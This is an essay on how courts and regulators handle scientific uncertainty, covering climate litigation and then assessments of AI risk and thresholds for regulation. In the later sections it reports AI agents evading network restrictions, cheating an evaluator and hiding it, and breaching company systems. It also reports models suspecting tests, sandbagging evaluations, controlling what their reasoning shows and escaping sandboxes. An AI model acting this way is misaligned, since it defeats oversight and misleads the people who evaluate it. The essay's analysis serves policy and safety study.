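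The courts chose the bottom of the range for a legal reason. The district court held that ordering a cut of more than 25% would intrude on the government's freedom to make policy. The appeal court called 25% a minimum and warned that even the full scenario might not keep warming within 2 °C, but someone who reads only the order could easily think scientists considered a 25% cut sufficient.

The state objected that the IPCC had written about developed countries as a group and that no single country had to match the group's figure. This was its best argument, because the finding did not show how the countries should share the work. The appeal court replied that the Netherlands had one of the highest incomes per person in the group, and that the state had not explained why it should do less than the average. That is a reasonable view of fairness, but the court filled the gap in the finding by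 requiring the state to justify doing less, and the state lost because it had not done so.

The state also argued that the IPCC's next report, from 2013–2014, had superseded the range. That report described many routes to the 2 °C target and gave no percentages for 2020. The appeal court noted that 87% of the scenarios assumed people would later remove CO2 from the atmosphere, and it thought it highly uncertain that the technology would be available. The court was right to check this assumption, because a route that depends on untested technology is a weak reason to delay emission cuts. Its explanation for the missing percentages, that the IPCC had moved on to targets for 2030, was plausible but closer to a guess.

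The Dutch government's own record damaged its case. It had aimed for a 30% cut until 2011, and in 2009 a minister had told parliament that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25–40% to keep the 2 °C target within reach. It then switched to a 20% target for the EU as a whole without giving a scientific reason. The Supreme Court stressed this missing explanation, along with the wide international support for the range. The IPCC thus did not have to be certain for the 25% figure to become binding. It became binding partly because governments had kept repeating the finding and the Dutch government could not explain why it had stopped following it.

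Uncertainty in the government's forecasts also counted against the government. Officials expected a 23% cut by 2020, with a margin of 19 to 27%, so the country might have reached 25% without further action. The appeal court held that the dangers of climate change were too serious to accept the risk of falling short. It also held that the state could not refuse to act just because the ordered cut was not fully certain to work, since a high degree of plausibility was enough.

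Copying can introduce errors even in the numbers. The unofficial English translation of the Supreme Court's judgment gives the range as 25–45% in one place and dates the 2007 report to 2004 in another. The first error did no harm because the order used only the lower end of the range.

According to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, the government met the target at the end of 2020, but emissions rose again after the Covid-19 lockdowns and the cut fell below 25% in later years. The order also left out part of the science. Warming depends on the total CO2 emitted over time, and an order about a single year does not limit that total.

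### When uncertainty excuses an agency from deciding

In the United States, the main dispute has been over whether the government must regulate greenhouse gases at all. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for a pollutant from new vehicles if the agency judges that it contributes to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 2003 the EPA declined to regulate greenhouse gases, partly because of scientific uncertainty.

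The US Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held that the EPA could rely on uncertainty only if the uncertainty was so profound that the agency could not make a reasoned judgement on whether greenhouse gases contribute to global warming, and that the agency then had to say so. Doubts about other features of climate change were not enough.

The test separates doubt about details from doubt about the question an agency must answer under the statute, a distinction that tobacco companies had deliberately blurred. It uses no percentage. Congress had already written a kind of qualifier into the law with the phrase "may reasonably be anticipated," which requires less than proof, so an agency can admit that it is unsure about a danger and still have a duty to act on it.

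In its 2009 endangerment finding, the EPA concluded that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare. It relied heavily on assessments by the IPCC and by American scientific bodies. The IPCC's 2007 report had called it "very likely" that greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since the middle of the 20th century. The evidence for the finding included that qualifier, but the finding had to be a yes or a no. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012 and rejected the argument that the EPA had to specify how much risk counts as endangerment.

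The EPA rescinded the finding on 12 February 2026. Jones (2026) explains in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* that the finding had supplied a legal basis for regulating vehicle emissions, while separate standards set the requirements. This arrangement is bumpy in Kolber's sense because withdrawing a yes-or-no finding removes the basis for every standard that depends on it. When new evidence changes a carbon budget, by contrast, a government can adjust its targets by a similar amount.

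One of the EPA's reasons for the reversal was that regulating vehicle emissions would be "futile". *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post that supports the reversal, quotes the opponents' account of how the agency reached this conclusion. They say the EPA's proposal relied on a draft report by the Climate Working Group, whose members they describe as hand-picked climate sceptics. In the final rule, the EPA claimed not to rely on that report and substituted a new analysis whose methods, data and assumptions it had not previously disclosed. If this account from one side of a continuing lawsuit is accurate, outside experts had no opportunity to question the uncertainties in the new analysis before the rule became final.

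A claim of futility differs from a claim that the science is uncertain. An agency could accept every IPCC finding about the cause of warming and still argue that American cars make too little difference to matter. The Dutch government similarly argued that its extra emissions cuts would have no measurable effect on global temperatures, and it lost. The German judges also refused to let Germany, with 2% of the world's CO2 emissions, excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions. Neither ruling shows how American judges will rule, since their case depends on the wording of an American statute.

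The litigation has moved slowly. Opponents filed the first challenge on 18 February 2026, and a coalition that included Massachusetts and California followed on 19 March. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) reports that in April the federal appeals court in Washington postponed the main written arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions. On 29 July a large group of challengers asked the court to suspend the case for 30 days so that the EPA would redo part of its analysis. Jones reports that the case was still pending on 19 November, and that filing it had not restored the finding. States, cities and campaign groups are also asking the same court to overturn the EPA's partial repeal of carbon limits for power plants.

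### "Unequivocally the dominant cause"

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Advisory opinions don't bind states in the way a judgment does, but national courts and governments often treat them as authoritative. According to Carbon Brief's *ICJ* (2025), the judges concluded that people harmed by human-caused climate change may be entitled to reparations. IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) records that the opinion was unanimous and emphasised the IPCC's role in providing the best available science.

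The law firm Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* quotes the Court as accepting that greenhouse gas emissions from human activity are "unequivocally the dominant cause" of the warming since the mid-20th century. The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, is more cautious. It calls it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, and that human activities have caused the rise in greenhouse gas concentrations since around 1750. But it rates it only "very likely" that greenhouse gases were the "main driver" of warming in the lower atmosphere since 1979, meaning that they caused more than half of it. The Saudi delegation had opposed wording like "dominant" when governments approved the summary.

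The Court may have taken its phrase from another IPCC text, but compared with the 2021 summary, it uses the strongest available word for a claim that the scientists had graded by certainty. This does little harm to the general conclusion. Allan and colleagues put the observed warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019 at 1.06 °C, and the likely contribution of greenhouse gases at 1.0 to 2.0 °C. Even the lower end accounts for nearly all of the warming. The range extends above the observed figure because other human influences, mainly airborne particles, have had a cooling effect.

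The difference would matter more in a claim for reparations, because claimants usually suffer from a particular flood or drought, not from the global average temperature. The IPCC is less certain about the causes of such changes. Allan and colleagues write that human-caused climate change is "likely" the main driver of the increase in heavy rain over land, and they have only "medium confidence" that it has contributed to more agricultural droughts in some regions. A lawyer who applied the global finding's "unequivocally" to a farmer's lost harvest would misstate the evidence.

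The judges also recalled that even 1.5 °C of warming is not considered safe for most nations and communities, as IISD's *Highlights and images for 23 July 2025* (2025) notes. But a temperature alone doesn't determine how hard states must try to stay below it. One government could plan for a global carbon budget of 500 gigatonnes and another for 300, and both could say they were aiming for 1.5 °C.

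### Where the probability went

People chose an explicit probability of staying within a temperature limit only when they had to convert that limit into tonnes of emissions, because the calculation requires one. In Germany, expert advisers made that choice. Parliament had chosen a temperature, and the judges used the advisers' 67% without deciding whether the constitution required a higher chance or allowed a lower one.

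In the Dutch case, the probability attached to the link between 450 parts per million and 2 °C was left out early. By the time governments were repeating "25 to 40%", few readers could have known that the range depended on that probability. The American finding never included a numerical probability, because the statute required a judgement about danger.

The German reasoning is the easiest to update because it states the temperature, the probability and the national share separately. Anyone with newer IPCC figures can change one of them and recalculate the budget. Nobody can update the Dutch 25% this way, because it combines a scientific range, a view about fairness and a limit on what judges may order.

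## How AI assessments and capability reports state uncertainty

The German judges could use a carbon budget because it came with a stated probability. Officials who want to base a rule on findings about AI have less information about how certain those findings are. The two main international assessments of AI seldom attach a probability to a finding, and they mostly use words such as "likely" in the everyday sense.

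### Everyday words and a few forecasts

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), made up of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, published a preliminary report in July 2026. The report doesn't define a scale for likelihood or confidence. Instead, the members qualify the whole text with a single statement affirming their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings" ("unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous"). Members don't have to endorse every point, and the report doesn't record who doubted what, so an official can't tell whether all 40 experts accept a given finding or a third of them have reservations.

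The panel is more specific about what it doesn't know. Near the end of the report, it lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effects of AI on jobs, the effectiveness of governance measures, and the misuse of biology and chemistry. It writes that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed to make bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. That caveat matters because novices with AI did no better than others in the main task of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. In the executive summary, however, the panel warns that AI may help novices misuse biotechnology and omits the caveat.

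*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts evidence gaps closer to the findings by discussing them in each section. Its executive summary and capabilities chapter still express uncertainty in everyday words. They use "likely" for a forecast (AI will automate many cognitive tasks), for an estimate of the present (fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America) and for a guess about something a company hasn't disclosed (OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5). Readers can't tell whether these three claims are equally probable. A table in the same chapter lists what "most experts agree" AI can and cannot do but gives no count, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%.

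Some forecasts include numbers. In a pilot study, researchers asked how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in general, gave 8%. Bengio and colleagues report both figures instead of an average, so readers can see how far the two groups disagree.

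Numbers also let readers measure how far off a forecast was, which they couldn't do if it only called a result "likely". Experts in another study thought there was an even chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The UN panel's report, published five months after this forecast appeared in the *International AI Safety Report*, gives a best score of 88%. The experts seem to have been about four years too cautious, although that score covers the first three tiers of the test, which may not be exactly the same problems.

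Bengio and colleagues give no probabilities for the overall course of AI. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, and they present four scenarios from the OECD. The absence of probabilities reflects a lack of consensus, but a policymaker may treat the scenarios as equally probable, which nobody has claimed.

### From report to summary to newspaper

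Both assessments lose qualifiers between the main text and the summary.

| Assessment | Main text | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940 | Over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945 |
| UN panel | Automated laboratories produced more than ten times as much data in materials research | Automated laboratories discovered materials more than ten times as fast |
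| *International AI Safety Report* | AI agents complete half-hour software tasks about 80% of the time | AI agents "reliably complete" some half-hour software tasks |

The first change makes an American figure seem to apply everywhere. The second equates data with discoveries, although a laboratory can produce ten times as much data without finding ten times as many useful materials. The third uses "reliably" for a system that fails one time in five. Bengio and colleagues write in the main text that this performance is probably not good enough for unsupervised use in many professions.

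Journalists then shorten the summaries. The UN panel's executive summary cites "one study" of "certain software tasks", in which the length of task that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. On the day of the report's release, Reuters wrote that AI's "task complexity is doubling every four to seven months", in a story carried by The Express Tribune as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). This wording omits the single study and the software tasks, so the claim seems to cover everything AI does.

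"Length" has also become "complexity". The study measures length by how long a task takes a human expert, and a long task need not be complex. Typing up 500 invoices takes longer than spotting a subtle flaw in a short proof. The UN report made this change before Reuters did, in a chart caption that describes the same measure as one of complexity. Bengio and colleagues use both words.

The range of four to seven months seems to combine an older trend with a newer one, since the panel's chart shows a doubling time of 6.6 months over the longer run and 4.6 months since October 2024. It is also easy to misread as uncertainty about a single rate. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, compared with eightfold for one that doubles every four months.

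The Reuters story kept other qualifiers, including the panel's view that it is unclear whether productivity gains from AI will lead to broader growth. The UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill was less careful in the UN's launch material, where he describes how AI can displace workers and widen inequality in places without strong institutions, and calls these realities "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The panel had reviewed published research rather than verifying it, and had named the effects on workers as one of the areas without confident conclusions.

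### The UN brief on loss of control

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, applies the panel's approach to a real incident involving AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. Between May and July, OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face. No human directed the individual steps.

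The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that the panel doesn't take this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This qualifier is well made because opponents of regulation can't fairly quote the missing estimate as reassurance, and supporters can't fairly quote the brief as a prediction of disaster.

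Other wording in the press release is less careful. The panel writes that the incident "leaves open whether safeguards designed today will work" once agents can understand them. The next sentence, "In simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling," is presented as a restatement but answers the open question. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) took its headline from that sentence. The story includes the open question but omits the panel's statement that it is not predicting a severe loss of control.

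The two assessments also define loss of control differently. The panel uses the term when humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". Bengio and colleagues use it when AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. An agent that often ignores instructions, but that engineers can isolate within a day, might meet the panel's definition but would not meet the other. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for such scenarios. In September, the panel saw no assurance that humans can reliably control today's agents. The incident probably explains much of this change, but the different definitions may explain some of it. A probability of "loss of control" would mean little without a stated definition.

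Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) question the panel's account of the cause in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents did what their set-up encouraged, because they had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They also object to treating the text that agents produce as evidence of motives. In their view, governments should rely on corporate liability, which would not require settling how probable a catastrophe is. They quote the panel's admission that it has no reliable estimate for outcomes such as human extinction.

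This argument is strong for the break-in itself, since a company can owe damages for it whatever the chance of extinction, but it is weaker for larger harms. The panel points out that courts may struggle to establish causation and that some losses would be too large for one firm to cover. Better security should prevent the next incident if poor security caused this one, but more capable agents may find a way around it if the cause was training that gave the agents harmful goals. One incident can't show which explanation is right, and both could be partly right.

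### METR's time horizons

The "four to seven months" figure is based on a study by METR, whose results contain several kinds of uncertainty. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and has an AI model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time the humans needed. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. In August 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about one hour to about four and a half hours.

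The choice of 50% matters a great deal. At an 80% success rate, the best systems of that time were limited to 25-minute tasks, according to Bengio and colleagues. METR uses a logistic curve, on which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles. Two points determine such a curve, so the first and last rows below are calculated from the other two.

| Success rate | Time the task takes a human expert |
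|---|---|
| 20% | About 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 99% | About 30 seconds |

The calculated rows are only as accurate as the assumed shape of the curve, but they show why "can accomplish" is too vague for a regulator. A hospital that wants to let an agent work unsupervised needs something like the 99% row. For cyberattacks, the 20% row is relevant because an attacker can try again. Five independent attempts with a 20% chance each give a 67% chance of at least one success.

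The confidence interval covers sampling error, the uncertainty from using a limited number of tasks and attempts, and it can be very wide. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, was a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR warned that the measurement was extremely noisy because the model was close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. To find where a model starts to fail, testers need tasks that it fails, and few of METR's tasks were long enough.

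The upper end of that interval is about 16 times the lower end, or four doublings. At one doubling every 4.6 months, that is a year and a half of progress. Developers have released stronger models since, so the 14.5-hour figure doesn't show what AI can do now. The width of the interval still matters, because the problem gets worse as models improve. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that models now achieve almost perfect scores on a growing number of tests, which can then no longer be used to distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

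### What the interval leaves out

A test result also depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability, including what instructions, tools and computing time they gave the model. Bengio and colleagues note that a model can perform better after release if users give it more computing time. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that these testers didn't get it to do so. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider it difficult to prove that a model cannot do something dangerous.

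Other errors push scores up. If a model's training data included the test questions, the model may have memorised the answers. Most developers neither track nor disclose this problem. A regulator can't correct for both kinds of error with a standard allowance, because one kind raises scores and the other lowers them, and their sizes differ from test to test.

Even an accurate test score may be a poor guide to risk outside the test. METR's tasks leave out some difficulties of real projects, such as incomplete information and coordinating with others. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down by 19% on complex tasks. They call the difference between test results and practical use the "evaluation gap", and think tests often overstate how useful AI is. It would be risky to assume that tests overstate danger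 by the same amount, because a criminal can choose the tasks that AI does well, while an employee has to do whatever the job requires.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. The UN panel warns that such a model could hold back on tests of dangerous abilities, either on its own or because someone instructed it to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports on tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

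Testers can count such cases when a model writes out its reasoning. But the institute also found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A future report could therefore give a figure lower than 96% either because models had become less suspicious or because they had stopped writing their suspicions down. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

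### What a developer's "low" tells a regulator

Developers reduce all of this uncertainty to single words. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as "low", according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic had tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain it. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

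A regulator can infer from these figures that Mythos 5.2 behaved much better in this test than Mythos 5. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 means nothing by itself, because even with 1,000 scenarios (a number assumed for illustration), chance alone could move each figure by about one percentage point.

The regulator can't turn "low" into a probability of harm. The word could refer to the risk per task, per year or over the whole time the model is in use. It could mean that the total risk is low, or that the model adds little to the risk from models already on the market. The 3.1% figure can't serve as that probability either, because the company had weakened the sandbox on purpose.

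The rating also depends on how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than its other recent models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK institute's 96% comes from different tests, but at that rate only about 40 of every 1,000 cases would show what the model does when it hasn't mentioned a possible test, and it might have silently suspected one in some of those.

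Comparing ratings is difficult even within one company. In 2025, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by its models at the time as "very low, but not completely negligible". Its later rating of "low" could mean that the risk has grown, or the wording could differ because the later rating covers unsafe high-stakes behaviour instead of sabotage. A regulator who noticed the change would have good reason to ask Anthropic about it but not enough information to draw a conclusion.

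Companies can use similar words for different things. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework uses "High" for a level of capability. In biology, for example, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The same model could still pose a low risk if its safeguards worked well. OpenAI defines its term, so outsiders can argue about the definition, but someone who places "High" on the same scale as Anthropic's "low" will misunderstand both.

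The UN panel observes that developers set their own risk thresholds, without standardised evaluations or outside verification. A company that rates its own model has a commercial interest in the result. The rating may still be right, but an official should treat it as the view of an informed and interested party. Before a rule could rely on it, the rating would need at least a numerical range or a ranking against named models, a description of the harm, and the assumptions about safeguards that, if wrong, would change the rating.

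### How far the climate model transfers

In 2024 one member of the AI safety field proposed that AI safety writers adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms, particularly in texts for the public. Climate scientists had used and refined the terms for decades in a similarly controversial field, and sharing their vocabulary would mean readers didn't have to learn a new one. One reply suggested putting the number or range in brackets every time a term appears, so that readers wouldn't need a table of definitions. Experiments by Budescu and by Wintle and colleagues support that suggestion.

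The best objection, included in the proposal itself, is that AI safety writers sometimes need to express probabilities too extreme for the IPCC's terms to distinguish. The lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%. It would apply both to a catastrophe with an annual chance of 1 in 150 and to one with an annual chance of 1 in a million. Over a century, the first has about a 49% chance of happening at least once, and the second has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. Reports on very severe outcomes therefore need to give the number, because the term adds little information.

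A fixed vocabulary also can't stop findings from going out of date. The IPCC's range for climate sensitivity barely changed between 1990 and 2013, but measurements of AI capability can change within months. Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, and reported that the best systems had a time horizon of just over two hours. In the same month, METR published an estimate for Opus 4.6 whose lower bound, 6 hours, was above the upper bound for GPT-5. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, ten months after the first. If time horizons keep doubling every 4.6 months, they will become about 4.5 times as long over those ten months. Findings about AI therefore need a date and the names of the models tested, more than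 most climate findings do.

Evidence about AI is harder to grade when the data are private. Other scientists can follow the traceable accounts in IPCC chapters back to published research, but according to the UN panel, government experts on AI mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. An author team can still grade this evidence, but it should give a lower grade to results that nobody outside the company can check.

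Both international assessments report rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can do, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two teams working from separate data. Both rely on METR's measurements. Yoshua Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the panel behind the other assessment, and that panel repeatedly cites the report.

The deepest difference is that climate scientists agree on why carbon dioxide warms the planet and disagree mainly about how much, whereas experts often disagree about how AI produces its effects. The UN panel describes a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters about the effect of AI on the US economy. Most of their disagreement remained even when they assumed the same rate of AI progress, because they disagreed about how labour markets would respond. Better measurements of AI models would not resolve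 that. In their dispute over the OpenAI incident, the panel and Tucker and colleagues also largely agree on what happened but explain it differently.

Under the IPCC's existing guidance, authors report only evidence and agreement in such cases. By that standard, the panel was right not to put a probability on a severe loss of control. It in effect reported low agreement when it observed that some experts find human extinction plausible and others dismiss it, a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote.

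The IPCC's method of grading evidence and agreement works well for AI, but its likelihood scale works only for narrow claims with a clear outcome and enough data. Besides METR's measure of task length, the panel's chart includes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests. The index rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. These two fairly separate measures both suggest that progress has sped up, but only METR's supports a particular doubling time. A report that followed the IPCC's advice to grade linked findings separately might therefore read: "AI progress on standard tests has sped up since 2024 (medium evidence, high agreement). The length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time has doubled about every 4.6 months since October 2024 (limited evidence, from one organisation)."

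## Setting a threshold when the evidence is uncertain

How probable a harm must be before a duty should apply depends on how bad two possible mistakes would be, so even a carefully graded finding about AI doesn't settle it. A regulator could require a precaution against a harm that would never have happened (a false alarm), or require nothing and the harm happens (a miss).

### Weighing false alarms against misses

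The probability of harm is p. Acting when no harm was coming (a false alarm) causes a loss of A, and not acting when harm was coming (a miss) causes a loss of B. The expected loss is therefore (1 − p) × A for a regulator who acts and p × B for one who doesn't. Acting has the lower expected loss when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, so the rule is to act when p is greater than A/(A + B).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Suppose two regulators accept the same science, which puts the probability of harm at 2%. The one using the 1% threshold should act and the other should do nothing, even though the precaution will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

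Doctors use the same rule. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe its original medical form, in which a doctor treats a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung.

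The threshold depends on how bad each kind of error would be. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) applies the rule to software that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. As the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the threshold for treating a patient as having the condition falls from 38% to 22%. Thresholds can also exceed 50%. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a system decides whether to keep a donated kidney in the normal order of offers. If wrongly keeping it there is twice as bad as wrongly taking it out, the system should keep it only when the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

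The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer someone's values from their threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a regulator who waits until harm is "more likely than not" treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm, which few regulators would defend for an engineered virus.

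The cost of a miss should include only the harm that the precaution would have prevented. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and the harm costs 100. If the safeguard always works, a miss costs 99 more than acting, and the threshold is 1%. If it prevents only half the harm, acting costs 1 + 50 = 51 when the danger is real, so a miss costs only 49 more. The threshold rises to 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. As a shortcut to the threshold, Djulbegovic and colleagues divide the harm of a treatment by the share of bad outcomes it prevents.

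They also warn against counting the same uncertainty twice, which is easy to do with AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can help someone build a weapon and, if it can, a 5% chance of an attack that costs 2,000. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.05 × 2,000 = 20. An analyst might instead multiply the 1% overall probability of an attack by 100, the average loss if the model has the ability. This counts the 5% twice and gives an expected loss of 1, so a worthwhile safeguard costing 10 would look like a waste of money.

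For most AI risks, nobody knows the costs of a miss and a false alarm well. If a miss might cost from 20 to 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.1% to 4.8%, so the formula rarely gives a regulator a single number to use. It is more useful for checking whether the regulator can defend the cost ratio that a proposed threshold implies.

### When the spread matters

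A serious objection to putting so much effort into confidence grades and ranges is that they can make no difference to the decision. The expected loss from not acting is p × B, so if p is uncertain, only its average affects the result. Suppose one panel is sure that the probability of harm is 1%, and another thinks 0.1% and 1.9% are equally likely. Both averages are 1%, so a regulator who minimises expected loss should treat the two findings identically when making a single decision that nobody can postpone or change.

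This is correct, but regulators seldom face such a decision. The spread matters when they can learn more before committing. Take the safeguard that costs 1 and always prevents a harm costing 100. At an average probability of 1%, requiring it and skipping it both have an expected cost of 1. Suppose a study could show which of the second panel's two values is right. If the value is 0.1%, the regulator skips the safeguard and faces an expected loss of 0.1. If it is 1.9%, the regulator requires the safeguard and pays 1. The average is 0.55, so the study is worth up to 0.45, almost half the cost of the safeguard. The study would be worth nothing to the first panel, which already knows the probability.

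The calculation assumes that no harm occurs while the study runs and that the regulator can still act afterwards. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can add filters later, but one that has published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) can't recall them, so later knowledge is much less useful. A wide spread is therefore a reason to delay irreversible steps even when the average probability is low.

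The spread also matters when experts dispute the probability, because there may be no agreed average. Suppose one expert puts the chance of harm at 0.01% and another at 4%. The ordinary average is about 2%, above a threshold of 1%. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is 0.2%, below the threshold. The choice of averaging method therefore determines whether the duty applies. Regulators can make that choice visible by showing the result for each expert, or by demanding more confidence at higher stakes, as Hill proposed for climate findings.

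Finally, when the spread is wide, the estimate will probably change. If the rule will be in force for years, legislators need a way to change the threshold without passing a new law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends mechanisms for updating thresholds, and for replacing the measure itself if it stops working. Frequent changes disrupt developers, who plan their products around the threshold. Where the evidence is stable, that disruption is a good reason to leave the threshold alone.

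### Who should make the value judgement

Choosing the ratio of A to B means judging how bad each mistake would be. Many scientists would prefer to leave that to politicians, but the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* explains the argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
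2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one may be a mistake.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when drawing a conclusion from incomplete evidence. In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker illustrates the fourth premise with the example that people would demand stronger evidence that a new medical procedure is safe for children than that a batch of shampoo bottles meets its quality standard.

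In *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise. He argued that scientists should assign probabilities and leave others to act on them, partly because people use the same finding for many purposes. A 15% chance that Model M helps novices might justify an inexpensive filter but not a ban. If the panel simply "accepted" or "rejected" the claim, its verdict would suit at most one of these decisions. If it reports 15%, each official can compare that with the threshold for their own decision.

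Isaac Levi defended scientists differently in 1960. He argued that by joining a profession, scientists commit to its standards, such as rejecting a hypothesis when a result at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if the hypothesis were true. The individual then doesn't have to weigh consequences. But this only moves the value judgement to the profession, and a convention for publishing papers may not suit the harms a regulator has to weigh. An official who treats "no significant effect" in an AI trial as proof of safety is applying a standard that nobody chose for judging risks from dangerous viruses.

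In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), Katie Steele replies to Jeffrey that advisers must usually report in a prescribed form, which may be coarser than what they believe, and that fitting a belief into that form can require a value judgement. Suppose a panel's evidence points to a probability between 60% and 72%. On the IPCC's scale, the panel could choose "likely" (66–100%) or "about as likely as not" (33–66%). Neither term fits exactly, so the panel has to consider which would mislead readers more, and how much harm that would do. If a rule covers only dangers rated "likely", the panel's choice of term determines whether it applies.

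Parker points out that coarse scales can also reduce the influence of values. Climate scientists make many choices when they build a model, and some of these may reflect which predictions society cares about. A different choice might change a precise probability from 71% to 74%, but both are "likely". This is compatible with Steele's argument, because small differences usually leave the term unchanged, but near a boundary the adviser's judgement can determine which term is used. If the adviser prints the range beside the term, for example "likely (60–72%)", and notes that it straddles the boundary, officials can see when this has happened.

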